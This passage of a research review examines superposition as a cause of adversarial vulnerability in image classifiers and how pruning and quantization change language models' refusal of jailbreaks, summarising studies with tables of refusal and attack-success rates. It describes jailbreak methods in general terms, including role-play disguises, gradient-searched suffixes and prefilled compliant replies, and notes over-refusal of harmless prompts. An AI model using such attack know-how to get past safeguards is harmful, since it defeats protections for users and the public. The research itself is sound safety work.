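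Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the prediction about width more directly, with networks that do classify. Each input lists evidence for $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ numbers and computes $k$ logits from them. The correct class after any perturbation is known exactly, so they could exclude attacks that really changed the answer. To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$, the best $l_2$ perturbation points along

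$$W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$$

where $W_e$ is the compressing matrix and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions that the final layer uses to read the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When $m$ equalled $k$, the network learned perpendicular directions and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2, with the number of classes in brackets.

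| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2) | 92.0% (5) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4) | 87.2% (10) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6) | 59.0% (15) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8) | 33.5% (20) |

Adding classes also makes the task harder by narrowing the gap between the two largest totals, so comparing results down a column does not isolate the effect of superposition. It is fairer to compare eight classes in two dimensions with ten classes in five. The network's robust accuracy was only 11.1% on the first task and 87.2% on the second, even though the first has fewer classes. Small size alone does not explain this difference, because with one class per dimension the narrower network was more robust than the wider one.

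Interference is related to the concentration of sensitivity in a few directions, but two networks can have the same concentration and different interference. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with two networks, A and B, that each represent three classes in two dimensions. The first two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in both networks. The third is $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ in A and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$ in B. Both sets of directions have the same singular values, so a measure of concentration gives the same result for both. If each network uses the same directions to store and read the classes, an $l_2$ attack of size $\epsilon$ from the first class to the second can shift the gap between their logits by $1.41\epsilon$ in A and $2\epsilon$ in B. Evidence for the third class interferes with this decision only in B.

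### Tests in image classifiers

No one can list the features of an ordinary network in advance, so researchers have to estimate them. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few of many learned directions. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet networks that other researchers had adversarially trained with $l_2$ budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. When each autoencoder could use the same number of directions per input (8, 16 or 32), it rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis infer that robust networks have less superposition, since crowded features should be harder to separate. (They describe the networks as ResNet18s but give layer widths from 256 to 2,048, which are those of a ResNet50.)

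They could think of no other change that would lower the reconstruction error, but one follows from the feature account. If adversarial training makes a network stop using non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store in the same number of neurons. Superposition would then fall even if the vulnerability had come from the discarded features rather than from superposition.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with another measure. They calculate each learned direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder and define the effective number of features as

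$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}$$

Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value. In tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, adversarial training sometimes increased the effective number of features while making the network more robust. The number rose on simple tasks when the network had ample capacity, but fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

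This result contradicts the claim that a network must give up superposition to become robust, but the measure is indirect. $F$ depends on how evenly the network uses its features, not on how much their directions overlap. Four features with activation shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as 2.6 effective features, but would count as 4 if the network used them equally. Adversarial training could therefore raise $F$ by spreading activation more evenly, without increasing interference.

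Stevinson and colleagues avoided sparse autoencoders by studying the final layer, where the weights directly give the direction for each class. They inserted a bottleneck of $m$ dimensions before the final layer of a vision transformer and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on clean images, images attacked by PGD with a budget of 2/255, and images with common corruptions such as blur and noise.

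| Bottleneck | Clean | PGD | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 dimensions | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 dimensions | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 dimensions | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

They take the nearly flat PGD column as evidence that vulnerability is more than a general loss of capacity, which would have lowered accuracy on both attacked and corrupted images. But the same column also counts against the superposition account. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between class directions from about 0.61 to 0.12, yet robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, and as a share of clean accuracy it fell from 20% to 15%. Crowding in the final layer therefore cannot be the main source of this network's vulnerability. The vulnerability could still come from crowding in earlier layers, which the experiment did not widen.

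Their main positive result concerns the direction of attacks. For each attack, they compared how the perturbation changed the logits of uninvolved classes with the changes predicted from overlaps in the final layer. The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with ten dimensions. This shows that interference affects what an attack does to the other classes, but it is only weak evidence that interference made the attack possible. Once an attack moves the activations from one class direction towards another, the overlaps determine much of the change in the remaining logits.

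Training can also create a bottleneck that isn't built into the architecture. In a transformer with 384-dimensional activations, stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reduced the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So the number of neurons in a layer is a poor guide to how crowded its features are.

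In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) judge that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that it is unresolved how common or necessary this mechanism is in deep networks. Their reading is fair, since Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

### Objections to the toy-model evidence

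The original experiment established only a correlation. When Elhage and colleagues made the features sparser, the network stored more of them, which also gave the attacker more features to exploit. The vulnerability could therefore come from the number of features rather than their overlap. Later experiments partly address this problem. Gorton and Lewis changed superposition through adversarial training while keeping the data the same, and Stevinson and colleagues changed the width. The width comparison is better evidence because adversarial training can also change which features a network stores.

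A second objection is that the measure of features per dimension depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight in a matrix quadruples $\|W\|_F^2/m$ but, in a ReLU classifier without bias terms, leaves every prediction the same. This rules out applying the measure to ordinary classifiers. It does not undermine the toy-model result, because the toy network uses the same matrix to compress and to reconstruct. Doubling $W$ would quadruple the values entering its final ReLU and ruin the reconstruction, so training fixes the scale. Elhage and colleagues also used a finer measure, the share of a dimension that each feature occupies, which does not depend on scale and gives broadly similar results.

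The most serious objection is that Huang and colleagues (2022) found deep, narrow networks to be more robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, the deep, narrow networks should have been less robust.

Whether this finding counts against superposition depends on how many features each layer has to store. Suppose two networks each have 1,000 neurons and learn 1,000 features, one with ten layers of 100 neurons and the other with two layers of 500. If each feature occupies only one layer and the features are spread evenly, both networks store one feature per neuron, so the narrow layers have no more superposition than the wide ones. If every layer has to carry all 1,000 features forward, the narrow network stores ten per neuron and the wide one stores two. Real networks probably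 lie somewhere between these cases, because later layers discard some information and combine the rest. Depth may also affect robustness in other ways. The finding therefore weakens the claim that narrower networks are more fragile, but refuting the superposition account would require measuring how many features each layer holds.

### Predictions for compressed networks

The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for a network that becomes narrower but keeps the same features. The table lists each account's predictions if clean accuracy stays the same.

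| Compression | Vulnerability from features in the data | Vulnerability from superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning scattered weights | Little change, mostly the same adversarial examples | Depends on which overlaps pruning removes or creates |
| Narrowing the layers | Little change | Greater vulnerability as the layers get narrower |
| Distilling into a narrower student | Depends on which features the student learns | Greater vulnerability than in a wide student with the same features |

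Pruning scattered weights has no single predicted effect because it leaves the number of neurons unchanged. In the example with three features, the directions can be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Deleting the two smallest nonzero weights leaves (1, 0), (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). The first feature no longer interferes with the others, while the second and third now point in opposite directions. Suppose retraining restores the shortened directions to length 1. An attacker who can change every feature by $\epsilon$ can then move the first readout by $\epsilon$ instead of $2\epsilon$, but can still move the other two by $2\epsilon$. Under an $l_2$ budget, the first readout's sensitivity falls from $1.22\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, while that of the other two rises from $1.22\epsilon$ to $1.41\epsilon$.

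Narrowing the layer has a clearer effect. If the layer loses its second neuron instead, the second and third features both have the value −0.5 in the remaining neuron, so no readout can distinguish them. The network has to rearrange its features with more overlap or drop some. Dropping features reduces interference but may lower clean accuracy.

Existing compression studies do not show which account is right. Neither account clearly predicts the large loss of robust accuracy that Merkle and colleagues measured after removing scattered weights. They also measured gains from filter pruning, which narrows the layers. Those gains are evidence against the superposition account, unless gradient masking produced them. The ordinarily trained ResNets of Ye and colleagues had no robust accuracy at any width, so they cannot show whether crowding features into fewer neurons reduces robustness.

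Transfer is also poor evidence for choosing between the accounts. A pruned copy inherits the original's arrangement of features, so under the superposition account the two should also share adversarial examples. Even independently trained networks can share an arrangement, depending on the data. In Stevinson and colleagues' constructed task, attacks transferred between such networks 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and 98% of the time when correlations linked all the classes. A distilled student could therefore share its teacher's weaknesses under either account.

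### Observations that could separate the accounts

The next-class experiment is better evidence, because networks trained on perturbed images with apparently wrong labels learned to classify ordinary photographs. Suppose an attack makes a network classify an image as a frog by activating features that have nothing to do with frogs but overlap with its frog direction. A new network trained on such images would learn to associate those unrelated features with frogs, which should not help it recognise real ones. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. This would explain the result if features that overlap in the network also tend to occur together in photographs. But then the perturbations contain patterns that help predict the class, as in the feature account, and superposition explains only how the network became sensitive to them.

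Interference between unrelated features fits better with the adversarial examples that Nakkiran calls bugs, which fool one network but contain nothing useful for other networks to learn. An accidental overlap in how one network arranges its features would have this effect. Crawford and colleagues found bugs mainly at small budgets, so interference may matter mostly at those budgets.

Distillation could test the effect of width more directly. An experimenter could train students of different widths to imitate the same ordinary teacher, match their clean accuracy and attack them at a budget of about 1/255. If crowding matters, robust accuracy should fall steadily as the students get narrower. If it stays flat, that would favour the feature account, unless the narrow students had dropped some of the teacher's features. The experimenter could then repeat the next-class experiment with perturbations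 made on the widest and the narrowest student, matched for how strongly they fool those students. If the narrow student's extra vulnerability comes from accidental overlaps, a new network trained with its perturbations should learn less about ordinary photographs than one trained with the wide student's.

Another test would change the overlaps without changing the width. In the constructed task, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. A comparable intervention in the middle layers of an image classifier would need a reliable way to find the features there. If the intervention reduced their overlap without changing which features the network used, any gain in robust accuracy would have to come from how the network stores them.

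## Compressed language models and resistance to harmful requests

Unlike someone attacking an image classifier, someone attacking a chat model wants it to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with a crime. Researchers call a prompt written for this purpose a jailbreak. It may disguise the request as role-play, for example, or add text found by an automated search. Jailbreaks usually have no perturbation budget, because the attacker can write anything.

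Refusal is a learned behaviour, so compression can damage it, just as it can damage a model's arithmetic. A model that has lost its refusal training in this way answers undisguised harmful requests. Adversarial sensitivity is a different weakness, in which the model refuses a plain request but answers a disguised version of it. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) makes a similar distinction between attacks on a model's input and damage to the model itself, which can come from quantization or noise in the weights.

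Suppose a model refuses 95% of plain harmful requests and 60% of disguised ones, while its compressed copy refuses 75% and 45%. More jailbreaks succeed against the copy, but disguising a request lowers its refusal rate by 30 points, compared with 35 for the original. The copy has lost some of its refusal training without becoming more sensitive to disguise. Researchers who test only jailbreaks can't distinguish a general loss of refusal from greater sensitivity to disguise, just as robust accuracy is hard to interpret without clean accuracy.

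Compression has made some language models refuse harmful requests more often and others less often. Rounding to 8 bits usually changes little. At 4 bits and below, the result depends on the model, the quantization method and even the particular rounding errors.

### A reported gain from pruning

The best-known claim of a benefit comes from Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*. They pruned three chat models with 7 billion parameters each, using a method called Wanda. It scores each weight by

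$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2$$

where $\|X_j\|_2$ is the overall size of input $j$ on sample text, and removes the lowest-scoring weights in each output unit. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 5 therefore outranks a weight of 0.3 on an input of size 1. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers and did not retrain. Attention layers hold roughly a third of the weights in such a model, so even 20% sparsity there removes only about 6% of the whole.

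The test set combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak templates. LLaMA-2 Chat's refusal rate rose by 8.5% on average. The best result came at 20% sparsity, but at 30% the model was less resistant than the original. Vicuna 1.3 improved moderately. Mistral Instruct v0.2, which had the lowest initial refusal rate, did not improve.

Two further tests add little support. Hasan and colleagues put requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, into the same templates. The original LLaMA-2 Chat already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and the best pruned version refused 5,706. They also tried only ten requests with an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to search for text to add to a request. It succeeded on four with the original model, and on five, four, none and four at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but Fisher's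 exact test, which suits such small samples, gives about 0.09. This result was also the most favourable of four comparisons, and 30% was the sparsity at which the hand-written jailbreaks had become more effective.

The main gain doesn't seem to come from garbled replies. Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant or incorrect attempts as successful jailbreaks, so a model that lost coherence should have scored worse. General ability also changed little at 20% sparsity, where accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 48.32% to 47.49%.

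These benchmarks can't show whether the pruned model had become more likely to refuse elaborate prompts in general, including harmless ones. Hasan and colleagues found that it assigned lower probability to the jailbreak templates than the original model did, and that its attention focused more on the harmful request inside them. They attribute both changes to a regularising effect of pruning. But a model that had partly lost the ability to follow unusual instructions might also assign the templates lower probability. A useful control would be to put harmless requests into the same ten templates and check whether pruning increases refusals there too.

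*Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) describes a later method that chooses which weights to remove with safety in mind. At 50% sparsity, it blocked 91.6% of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat but only 6.3% on Vicuna-7B, using the dataset from *Pruning for Protection*. The unpruned Vicuna blocked even fewer, but when both versions were given a prompt telling them to behave safely, the pruned one did worse.

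### What quantization does to refusal

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested the 13-billion-parameter versions of LLAMA2, LLAMA2 Chat and Vicuna. They compressed them with two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use sample text to limit the damage from rounding, and with three pruning methods that remove two of every four weights. The benchmark they used scores eight aspects of trustworthiness from 0 to 100, including toxicity, fairness and resistance to adversarial text.

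At 8 bits, no score fell by more than 3 points. At 4 bits, LLAMA2 Chat lost less than 5 points on every aspect and gained more than 5 on some, while pruning lowered at least three scores by more than 5 points. At 3 bits, GPTQ worsened the toxicity score by about 50 points but lowered MMLU by only about 8. The model answered about 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10–60% at higher precision, despite an instruction not to produce toxic content. It also stopped answering in the requested format on an unrelated test. Hong and colleagues infer that it refused less often because it had lost the ability to follow instructions in general, and a separate test of that ability supported them.

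Some of the reported gains also depend on how the benchmark treats refusals. A refusal counts as a wrong answer in the test of adversarial text but as a safe answer in the privacy test. The 8-bit model's fairness improved because it refused more than half of the questions, which also made it useless for the task. At 4 bits, GPTQ raised the ethics score from 54.1 to 76.3, but this score measures whether the model recognises immoral actions, not whether it refuses to help with them.

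Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, measured refusal more directly. The study tests six models with up to about 7 billion parameters on plain AdvBench requests, so a drop in refusal indicates lost refusal training. It compares 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ copies with copies in GGUF, a family of formats common on personal computers. The table lists the ten copies in which refusal fell by at least 10 points while text quality stayed about the same or improved. Quality is BERTScore, which measures similarity to reference text, and both columns give changes in percentage points.

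| Model | Format | Quality | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ, 4-bit | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ, 4-bit | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ, 4-bit | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.26 | −12.27 |
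| Mistral 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | −2.12 | −11.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The largest of these figures may be too high. When a second language model judged the replies, the biggest change for any GPTQ copy was 51.36 points, not 68.18. All ten copies still fell in the dangerous category, as they did with a different judge model. But the first judge found no change above 2.73 points in any copy that used Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit GGUF format. Bit width alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model keeps its refusal training.

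### When incoherent replies count as compliance

A badly damaged model may neither refuse nor help. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model counted as fulfilling the request. For the smaller model, the paper also counted replies in which more than 30% of the three-word sequences were repeats.

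| Precision | Qwen3-4B, fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B, fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 14.67% | 56.67% | 3.11% |
| 8-bit | 13.33% | 59.78% | 3.78% |
| AWQ | 11.00% | 60.22% | 7.55% |
| Plain 4-bit | 19.00% | 77.56% | 42% |

Much of the smaller model's apparent loss of safety at 4 bits could consist of repetitive text with little practical use to an attacker, although a repetitive reply can still contain something harmful. The 77.56% of replies counted as fulfilling the request and the 42% counted as repetitive add up to more than 100%, so at least 19.56% must have counted as both. That overlap is almost as large as the 20.89-point increase in fulfilment. The model's score on a programming test also fell, from 41.46% to 9.15%.

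The larger model stayed mostly coherent, which makes its result easier to interpret. The result is less certain, though, because the rise from 14.67% to 19.00% amounts to 13 more replies out of 300, about what chance could produce. On 426 requests without any jailbreak, scored by a different judge, the rate rose from 35.92% to 44.13%, which makes a real loss of refusal more plausible. The 4-bit model's success rate on ordinary user requests fell by 8.33 points, so the rise does not simply reflect a more helpful model.

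### More caution without better judgement

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) ran the control missing from *Pruning for Protection*. The study tested 4-bit copies of three small chat models on 400 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests in jailbreak style. Llama-3.2-3B answered 45.0% of them at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. This drop may not be a gain in safety, because the model's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 points, from 9.5%. Its refusal rate on plain harmless requests hardly changed.

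A lower threshold for refusal can explain both changes. Suppose the model gives each prompt a suspicion score and refuses above a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread. If every unanswered harmful prompt counts as a refusal, the measured rates imply that the two averages are 1.44 standard deviations apart in the original and 1.42 in the 4-bit copy. The copy is no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but its threshold is about 0.28 standard deviations lower. The lower threshold has some practical value, though it also makes the copy refuse more legitimate users.

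Kaya also had the models continue a reply whose first few words already complied with the request. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of 562 requests at 4 bits, compared with 18.0% at full precision. When Kaya labelled replies by hand, the increase was larger, at 19.4 points, but the margin of error was wide and no one else labelled them. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

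Kaya made several altered versions of each model to test whether any disturbance of the weights would have the same effect. If $W$ is the original weight matrix and $E$ is the rounding error, the 4-bit copy is $W+E$. A mirror version uses $W-E$, and six others replace $E$ with shuffled errors or random noise of the same size. The table gives the percentage-point change in harmful answers for the test in which each model had shifted.

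| Weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply started for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 8-bit copy | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Mirror version | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The mirror results are not significant on their own, but each differs clearly from the corresponding 4-bit result. Random errors of the same size had little effect on average, so a shift towards refusal or compliance depends on the specific pattern of rounding errors, not on the loss of precision alone. The evidence is less clear for Llama, because the three versions with shuffled errors averaged −4.8 points, almost half the effect of the actual rounding errors. Adding only half of the rounding error lowered the share of harmful prompts Llama answered by 5.8 points, while barely changing its predictions on ordinary text.

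This could explain why studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ made Llama 3.2 3B refuse much less often. In Kaya's tests, AWQ made no significant difference, and GPTQ lowered the share of harmful prompts the model answered by 5.2 points. The studies used different prompts and software, and each quantized copy has its own rounding errors.

Kaya's 8-bit copies also show why researchers should compare overall rates, not individual prompts. In the test with a prepared start, the judge's label changed for 3–10% of prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled out. Counting only the newly successful jailbreaks would have wrongly suggested that rounding made the models less safe.

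The table summarises the controls in the main studies.

| Study | Harmless requests | General ability | Garbled replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Not tested for refusal | Seven benchmarks and perplexity | Counted as successful attacks |
| Hong and colleagues | Refusals counted on benchmark questions | MMLU | Test of instruction-following |
| Kadadekar | Not tested for refusal | Text quality, MMLU and another benchmark | Coherence score |
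| Agnihotri and colleagues | Success on ordinary requests | Several benchmarks | Repetition check, smaller model |
| Kaya | Plain and jailbreak-style requests | Likelihood of ordinary replies | Separate label for incoherence |

### Compression that targets refusal

Refusal can be easier to damage than general ability because it may depend on a small part of the model. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, build on earlier findings that removing a few safety-critical neurons can substantially undermine refusal. They gradually remove such neurons during fine-tuning so that the model has to learn safe behaviour in its other parts, and report that this cut the success rate of some attacks by up to 90%. Kadadekar found that neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much quantization error as others. But this held for both dangerous and harmless copies, so it can't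 explain why only some lost their refusal training.

Several methods try to protect refusal during compression. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds a safety term to the quantization objective, which otherwise rewards only matching the original model's outputs, and reports good results with 4-bit weights and activations. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) protects the weights that matter most for fairness and safety. *Q-resafe* (2025) repairs safety in quantized models and treats the data used during quantization as a risk, including examples that encourage obedience but contain nothing harmful. For pruning, *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) detects when a prompt looks harmful and keeps the parts of the model important for refusal. In tests on LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B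 at a pruning ratio of 0.3, it reports refusal rates on WildJailbreak up to 50% higher than ordinary pruning with the same compute.

Pruning can also target harmful behaviour directly. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that this raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned and original models had nearly the same loss on unsafe prompts, which suggests that pruning preserved the model's ability to interpret them. But similar loss does not rule out indiscriminate refusal, because a model could interpret every prompt correctly and still refuse them all.

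*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested whether such gains come only from more refusals. Across models, larger reductions in harmful output tended to go with larger increases in refusal (correlation 0.656). The researchers then disabled the refusal mechanism in the pruned models. Llama-Instruct and two versions of OLMo still produced less harmful output, so pruning had changed more than refusal in those models. In Mistral-Instruct and a third version of OLMo, the gain disappeared, so it had depended on refusal.

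These targeted gains are poor evidence that surplus parameters cause vulnerability, because choosing weights by their effect on harmful behaviour is a form of training, as was Sehwag and colleagues' mask search.

None of these studies measures refusal in a distilled language model. Hong and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models, but these were trained separately, not distilled from the larger ones. The image experiments suggest that a student model learns its teacher's behaviour only as far as the training examples reveal it. A student trained only on answers to ordinary questions might therefore never learn to refuse harmful requests, even if its teacher refuses them.

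### How far the image results carry over

These studies mostly neither support nor weaken the explanation for why image classifiers are vulnerable. They measure whether a model still refuses harmful requests, which may change even if its sensitivity to small alterations stays the same. Neither a rise in harmful answers nor a rise in refusals after quantization is evidence about whether the model kept non-robust features.

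The closest comparison is Hong and colleagues' test of adversarial text, in which altered sentences lead a model to misclassify them. The separately trained 7-billion-parameter LLAMA2 Chat did more than 5 points better on this test than the 13-billion-parameter version. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the larger model kept its weakness, as the compressed image models did, although they took up no more memory than the smaller model. This evidence is limited because the test used a fixed set of altered sentences instead of new attacks on each copy.

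The language studies more strongly support the practical warning that a model can perform well on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to attack. Kadadekar's quantized models lost their refusal behaviour while maintaining text quality, much as Merkle and colleagues' heavily pruned classifiers lost robust accuracy while maintaining clean accuracy. The causes may differ, because the language models had learned to refuse harmful requests and compression could damage that behaviour, whereas the classifiers had never been trained for robustness.

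A direct test of adversarial sensitivity would need a compressed model that matches the original in how often it refuses plain harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Experimenters could then run the same automated attack on both models, with equal effort and several hundred requests, and try each model's successful jailbreaks on the other. Similar success rates and frequent transfer would extend the image result to language models. If the compressed model resisted much better and still answered harmless requests in the same style, that would be the first good evidence that compression can reduce a language model's adversarial sensitivity.
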